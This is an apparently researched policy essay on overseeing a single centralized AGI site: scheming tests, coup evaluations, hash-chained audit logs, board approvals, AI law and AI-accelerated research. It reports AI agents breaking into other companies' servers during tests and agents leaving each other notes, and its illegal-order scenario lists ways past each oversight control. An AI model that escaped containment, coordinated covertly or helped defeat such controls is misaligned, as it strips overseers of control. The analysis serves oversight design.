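An Internal Deployment Team of company staff would test each system before anyone in the company used it. The tests would look for scheming, meaning that the AI secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The team would report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide whether to allow internal use. If the board approved, it would write a policy on who could use the system and for what.

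Access would narrow as systems became more capable. A vetted security researcher might have full access, while a salesperson had little or none. The policy would also cover AI systems as users, since a company's agents may use its best model more often than its employees do. Software would flag unusual commands and lock out accounts that broke the limits. For the most sensitive uses, Stix and colleagues suggest adopting the rule for nuclear weapons that no one person can act alone.

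They also propose "coup evaluations", which would test whether a system would help someone seize power and how effective its help would be. They leave the design of these tests to later research. The tests would have to use the less restricted version of the system that staff often have.

The board could consist of outside experts whom the company appoints, but they might hesitate to offend it. For systems that matter to national security, the board could consist of government officials, who would be more independent of the company but poor judges of an order from their own government.

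The framework also gives selected government agencies the test results, the access policy and a joint emergency plan. In return, the government might help with energy and physical security, which a large single site needs. The public would get only an outline, partly to avoid fuelling a race. Legislators, courts and foreign customers would know little more unless the agencies chose to tell them.

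### Records that insiders can't secretly change

Auditors need to know who told the system to do what. Harris and Harris call for "digital chains of custody", and Stix and colleagues want detailed logs. A common way to protect a log uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

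code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

Altering an old log entry changes every code after it. The operator could recalculate all of them to hide the change, so someone outside has to hold a recent code for comparison. The site could send a 64-character code to a court every hour without revealing anything about the log's contents.

This protects only what is in the log. An insider could still load the weights onto machines that keep no log. To prevent that, inspectors would have to account for every AI chip, which is easier at one site than at twenty.

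Somebody also has to read the log. If 5,000 employees each give the system 100 instructions a day, reading them all for a minute each would keep more than 1,000 reviewers busy full-time. About ten reviewers could check a random 1%. If a plot involves k instructions, the chance that the reviewers see at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If reviewers check a random 1% of instructions, they have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one instruction from a plot that takes 200, but only a 1% chance of seeing a plot that takes one. Random checks could therefore catch a long plot, if reviewers recognised what they saw. They would usually miss one short order that set thousands of agents to work, so orders of that kind need approval in advance.

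### Seven safety features for a state project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a government project. It proposes seven ways to make such a project safer, assuming that the United States has brought AGI development under direct government control. It takes no position on whether that would be wise.

One set of rules would govern how bad news reaches the leadership. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. Urgent warnings would travel on a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

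Employees who thought the project was taking dangerous risks could use a dissent procedure modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to examine the complaint and try to resolve it. The employee could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and could appeal.

Another feature would let even junior technical staff stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. They would go through one designated contact, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, partly to limit sabotage, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same contact, because an isolated data centre would have no remote off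 switch.

The board would be a civilian body of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. A supermajority of the board would have to give approval before the first stage of training, after that stage, before internal use, and before each expansion of what the model may access. At each point the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set limit. The NRC, for example, expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such a case for AI far more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects the rules to force pauses.

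Requiring a supermajority could matter a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing members the way they are appointed to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. If the AI project's board followed this model and needed four votes to proceed, any two members could block a dangerous step. With a simple majority, three members of the president's party could approve everything.

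Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules, possibly under a special inspector general with expertise in AI. A separate team would have the sole job of estimating the chance of catastrophe, so that the people who wanted to proceed wouldn't be the ones estimating the risk. But inspectors general are too easy to remove for this role. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

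The other three features address longer-term problems. One office would track rival countries' progress and plan for crises, including a coup from inside the project. A research programme would develop ways to verify international agreements on AI. The project would also limit the use of AI to do the research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

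### One illegal order

Suppose a project's director wants to force twelve opposition legislators out of office by having the system break into their phones, read their messages and draft threats. The site has all the controls described above.

| Control | How it could stop the order | How the order could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | The director has no right to instruct the system | A loyal operator gives the instruction |
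| Two-person approval | The second person refuses | Both are loyal, or the director says the targets are foreign agents |
| The model's training | The model refuses to break the law | The testing team supplies a version that obeys |
| Log and audit | An auditor finds the instruction and reports it | The director classifies the operation, or the operator uses machines without logs |
| Dissent procedure | An engineer reports the operation | No engineer outside the plot hears of it |
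| Board | The board halts the work | The board has authority only over technical safety |

Lying about the targets is the easiest way to get a forbidden operation approved, because it works even if the approvers are honest. They might see only a code name and a claim that the operation concerns foreign spies. To prevent this, the project could require a warrant from a judge who has seen the targets' names, as American law already does for some surveillance.

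A more basic problem is that Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board as far as possible to technical safety, so that the board doesn't become too powerful itself, and treats power concentration as outside the plan's scope. A system that reliably blackmails legislators on request may be technically safe, in which case the board would have no grounds to intervene. The company board that Stix and colleagues propose would handle this better, because it decides what people may use the system for. A state project would also need a body with that authority, perhaps a congressional committee on which both parties had to agree.

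If the lie failed, the director could need only four accomplices: two to give and approve the instruction, one to supply an obedient version of the model and one to hide the records. The director might be able to hire and dismiss all of them. The plot would be much harder if a court appointed the auditor and Congress appointed one of the approvers, because the director would then need accomplices in three institutions. Who appoints the checkers can therefore matter more than how many there are.

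### What EU law requires

Hacking legislators' phones and threatening legislators are already crimes in most countries. Laws written specifically for AI are meant to address risks earlier, by requiring developers to assess them and report problems. But lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for products that companies sell, so they are less suited to a system that never leaves its developer's site.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

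It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which can include using it themselves. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI, and to some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. The Act might apply, for example, if an American company's Paris office worked with an unreleased model.

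The main counterarguments rest on two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into service. A company that used its strongest model only to build the next one could try to rely on both. The period without oversight could be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

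The Act's preamble offers a possible compromise by saying that the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that wrote most of the code for a company's public products might not qualify for this exemption.

#### The planned investigations

Anthropic's testing incidents and the attack on Hugging Face may partly settle whether the operator can be held to rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the EU's AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its requests to developers cover security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models.

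The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is still assessing the replies.

People familiar with the plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, because they happened during tests. The Commission could answer that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. Agents that broke into another company's servers had reached the real world, but their developers had not meant to test them there, so it is unclear whether this argument would succeed. The result would also matter to other developers, including Google, which said in September that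 a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Even a clear ruling in the Commission's favour would have practical limits. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission would also have much less influence over an operator that kept its only system in Tennessee and sold nothing in Europe, because the threat of losing the European market would mean little to that operator.

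### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 is clearer about internal use. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

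SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. But the law doesn't require a licence, an outside audit or anyone's approval before a company starts using a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than two minutes of spending for a project that costs $300 billion a year, as Harris and Harris expected theirs to.

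SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most abuses of power. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons of mass destruction or an AI acting without human oversight. The director's plot against the twelve legislators would involve close human supervision and probably no deaths, so the law might never require the company to assess that risk.

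New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including on internal use. It creates an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Anthropic's voluntary delay

Companies can also restrict themselves more than the law requires. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees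 to safety-related projects.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). People who study internal deployment worry most about this kind of use, because a model with hidden aims could pass them on to its successor.

A two-week wait gives testers some time to find problems, but past problems have taken longer to surface. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own testing incidents. The wait also can't prevent trouble during training, which is when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another.

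The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while the field barely slows, since its rivals keep working and Anthropic itself continues smaller-scale research.

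The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes give something up for safety, but Anthropic could end the delay tomorrow without breaking any AI law. A company can make its promises more binding by putting them in the framework that SB 53 requires, because California can then fine it for breaking them. It can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

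### When the government runs the site

Most of these laws would no longer apply if the US government ran the system itself. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty could still bind the government, but it would have the enforcement problems described earlier.

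Criminal law is also weaker against a head of government than against a company director. A president who gave the order against the legislators could pardon any federal crimes committed by those who carried it out. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts.

Binding limits would therefore have to come mainly from Congress and the courts. Congress has been readier to restrain private companies than the government's own projects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make binding rules for commercial reactors, but the board that oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants can only demand access and a reply to its recommendations. It can't force the government to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI project's board to have binding authority like the NRC's, which would differ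 from how the United States oversees its weapons plants.

Congress also controls federal spending. The Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so that soldiers continue to depend on elected representatives. Congress could fund the AI project on similar terms and refuse to renew the funding if the project dismissed its auditors or ignored its board. The threat would be serious while the project needed hundreds of billions of dollars a year for chips and power, but much weaker if Congress let the project keep the income from selling its services.

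## How long the site would remain the only one

A legislature may need years to set up an oversight body, while a rival AI developer might need only months to match the system. All three views of a single facility depend on which happens first. A guarded site keeps a dangerous ability out of other hands only until someone else develops it. A sole holder can dominate governments only while they can't get an equally good system elsewhere. Members of a shared project have less reason to obey its rules once they could build an equal system alone.

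A lead of a few months would therefore limit both the protection and the danger. If the lead kept growing, either could become permanent.

### How far behind the followers are

No developer has a monopoly today, so the closest available measure of how long one might last is how far other developers trail the leaders. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. On that index, the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. An earlier study, covering 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

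These averages use a generous test, counting an open model as caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap grows to six months.

The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and about seven months for understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

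Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also compares open and closed models. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the index gives the top closed model a lead of just 3.3% over the top open one on the Arena Leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so the percentage means little by itself. At a rating of about 1,500, a 3.3% lead is about 50 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 57% of the time. That difference may be small in a chat but large in a week-long research task.

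Public scores probably make the followers look closer than they are. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap measured at four months would be nearly eight. However, some private testers ran the open models through outside hosting companies, and faults there may have made those models look worse than they are.

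Unreleased systems are a bigger problem, because Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results, and a model that only its developer's staff can use may have none. The employees who told Axios that their companies' strongest models were hard to contain were describing such models. Trailing developers can have unreleased models too, so the actual gap could be smaller or larger than the one measured by the index.

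None of these figures measures the lead over the nearest competitor, which is usually another closed American developer. As Cotra noted, the top three companies have been within a few months of one another.

### What lets a rival catch up

A discovery is easier to repeat once people know it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several other developers had similar models within months, and some used several times less computing power in training. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release.

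Rivals can also use distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a large number of answers collected from a stronger one. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens can be enough, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At the Fable 5.2 price given earlier, $40 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $160,000 and 100 billion $4 million, either of which a serious competitor could easily afford.

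A distilled copy of a model is usually worse than the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition, while the best of the smaller models distilled from it scored 73% and the smallest scored 29%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

Distillation also requires access to the model's answers. A site that served only its own staff would give rivals almost nothing to copy, whereas a public service would have to detect copiers among millions of customers. American companies want the US government to regulate Chinese distillation of their models, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

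Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. That doesn't always help a developer that is behind, because the leading one can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But a remote, guarded site would make recruitment harder, and researchers who refused to move there could take what they knew to a competitor.

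As computing gets cheaper, more people can run AI systems that match older leading models, even if no one matches the newest. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. A worldwide ban on other projects would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller computers.

A trailing model can also be good enough to do harm, so the leader's site could have the world's best hacking system without being the only place with a dangerous one. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

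The prospect of profit also attracts rivals. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the income and both make a profit. High training costs may therefore reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one.

### What keeps a rival behind

Chips are probably the leader's most durable advantage. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of a developer's computing budget goes to experiments, so a company with fewer chips can't test as many ideas or train as large a model. Epoch AI thinks developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the difference through cleverness and copying, though a big algorithmic breakthrough could change that.

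Governments can widen this advantage without changing the site. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which is also behind in making its own. For these reasons, Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about later years, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and could eventually make enough at home.

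Export controls don't hold back a competitor in the same country. If the operator's nearest rival were in California, the US government would have to merge it into the project or shut it down to keep the site unique.

Secrecy also helps the leader, but it makes the lead harder for outsiders to measure. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, giving as its reason that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

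CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argues that one developer's restraint works only until open models catch up, which it estimates will take about six months. It suggests using that time to give defenders the new abilities before attackers get them. Six months could be valuable to a guarded site, but its managers would need to know how they wanted to use the time.

### AI that speeds up its own development

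The leader could pull away, as in Cotra's example, if its AI sped up its research and rivals had nothing comparable. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

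IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Because the rater was also a Claude model, independent evaluators should check a sample of the ratings. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access to its systems to verify such figures.

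The 26% is a share of tasks and does not measure how much faster research became. If those tasks had taken up 26% of working time, Claude did them instantly, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also worked closely with people on most of the remaining tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

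Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes scores from other developers' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, but even this was open to dispute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one indicator in the private version, and that the private version also said the true figure might exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated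 research.

Forecasts differ on whether this will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that years of progress take months or less. Anthropic has said that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Epoch AI's April essay called the gains noticeable but not "game-changing", and predicted they would become so within a few years. The person who wrote Forethought's international plan has become less confident of a large speed-up.

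The people closest to the evidence mostly expect more acceleration, but fourfold or tenfold speed-ups are still forecasts. The main measurement so far is of a twofold speed-up at one company, with a wide margin of error.

### How a lead grows

A lead can be measured in months of progress at the old pace. Suppose that a rival is g months behind, that the leader now progresses s times as fast as before, and that the rival progresses r times as fast. Then

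time for the rival to reach the leader's present level = g ÷ r

leader's advantage at that moment = g × s ÷ r

With a rival six months behind, this gives:

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Time to reach the leader's present level | Leader's advantage by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.9 | 1 | 6 months | 11.4 months |
| 4 | 1 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 2 | 3 months | 12 months |
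| 4 | 4 | 6 weeks | 6 months |

Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader's progress speeds up fourfold. If the rival's pace doesn't change, the lead grows by three months every month. The rival reaches the leader's present level in six months, but by then the leader is ahead by 24 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival speeds up fourfold too, it reaches that level in six weeks, and the lead stays at six months of progress at the old pace.

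How long the site remains the only one depends less on how much the system speeds up research than on whether rivals get the same speed-up. Every developer with a good model can use it for research, and a company that sells its best model to programmers is also selling it to its competitors' programmers. An operator that kept the system inside one site would have the speed-up to itself, so its system would be more likely to remain the only one than a system offered to the public.

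Copying limits how far ahead the leader can get. If the leader moves at four times the old pace and a rival always reproduces its work six months later, the rival stays behind by 24 months of progress at the old pace. A rival that started six months behind and worked alone at the old pace would be 42 months behind after a year, and the gap would keep widening.

The leader may also run into obstacles first. If research starts to require bigger experiments than any existing site can run, the leader will slow down while the rival is still working through easier problems. That would make a permanent lead less likely, unless the leader had used its temporary lead to stop the rival, for example by persuading its government to cut off the rival's supply of chips.

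### Whether merging projects would slow the race

A government could try to create a sole leader by merging its country's AI companies. Forethought expects this to reduce racing within the country, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the merged project might still compete and regulation could have limited racing between separate companies anyway. Separate companies also have a reason to publish safety research, because it makes them look more responsible than their competitors.

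The effect on China is harder to predict. A merger that pooled the American companies' chips could extend the United States' lead, which would reduce its need to hurry and create time for a later pause. But China might respond by merging its own companies and speeding up, or by obstructing the American project. The project might also be difficult to stop, even with a comfortable lead, if politicians had presented it to voters as a way to beat China. Forethought's best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify.

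Some critics reply that merging would greatly slow AI progress. They cite fusion power, where many groups learned quickly in the 1960s until funding was concentrated on one kind of reactor and progress slowed. The Manhattan Project isn't a counterexample, they argue, because it largely started a field instead of merging an existing one. Others answer that fusion progress slowed because the problem was hard, and that recent private projects depend on better magnets and materials that nobody had in the 1960s.

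If the critics are right, a merged project would reach dangerous capabilities later, when security and safety research might be better. They therefore think one project and several should be compared at the same level of capability rather than on the same date.

A slower American project would also lose its lead unless China slowed down. The average gap is seven months. If a merger halved the American pace and China continued as before, that lead would disappear in 14 months. If China also sped up by half, it would disappear in seven. Someone who wants a merger to slow progress therefore needs an agreement with China, or good reason to think China can't keep going alone.

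China's shortage of chips is some evidence against Forethought's fear, because even a determined government can't speed up much without hardware. Merging MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, would still leave them with less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Larger Chinese companies have more to pool. Epoch AI sees signs of a stronger push towards AGI in China's latest five-year plan, and that push has begun without an American merger.

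Forethought's argument would look stronger if Chinese companies began sharing chips, or the Chinese government sharply raised its spending, soon after the United States announced a merger. A rise in spending that began before the announcement would be weak evidence that China was responding to the merger.

The critics' argument would gain support if the merged American project ran fewer kinds of experiment and took longer to produce each new model, despite having more chips. Faster progress, which Brundage expects from pooling, would count against it. Governments could test the argument on a small scale by having two companies share chips and research on one project, then comparing its progress with what each achieved alone.
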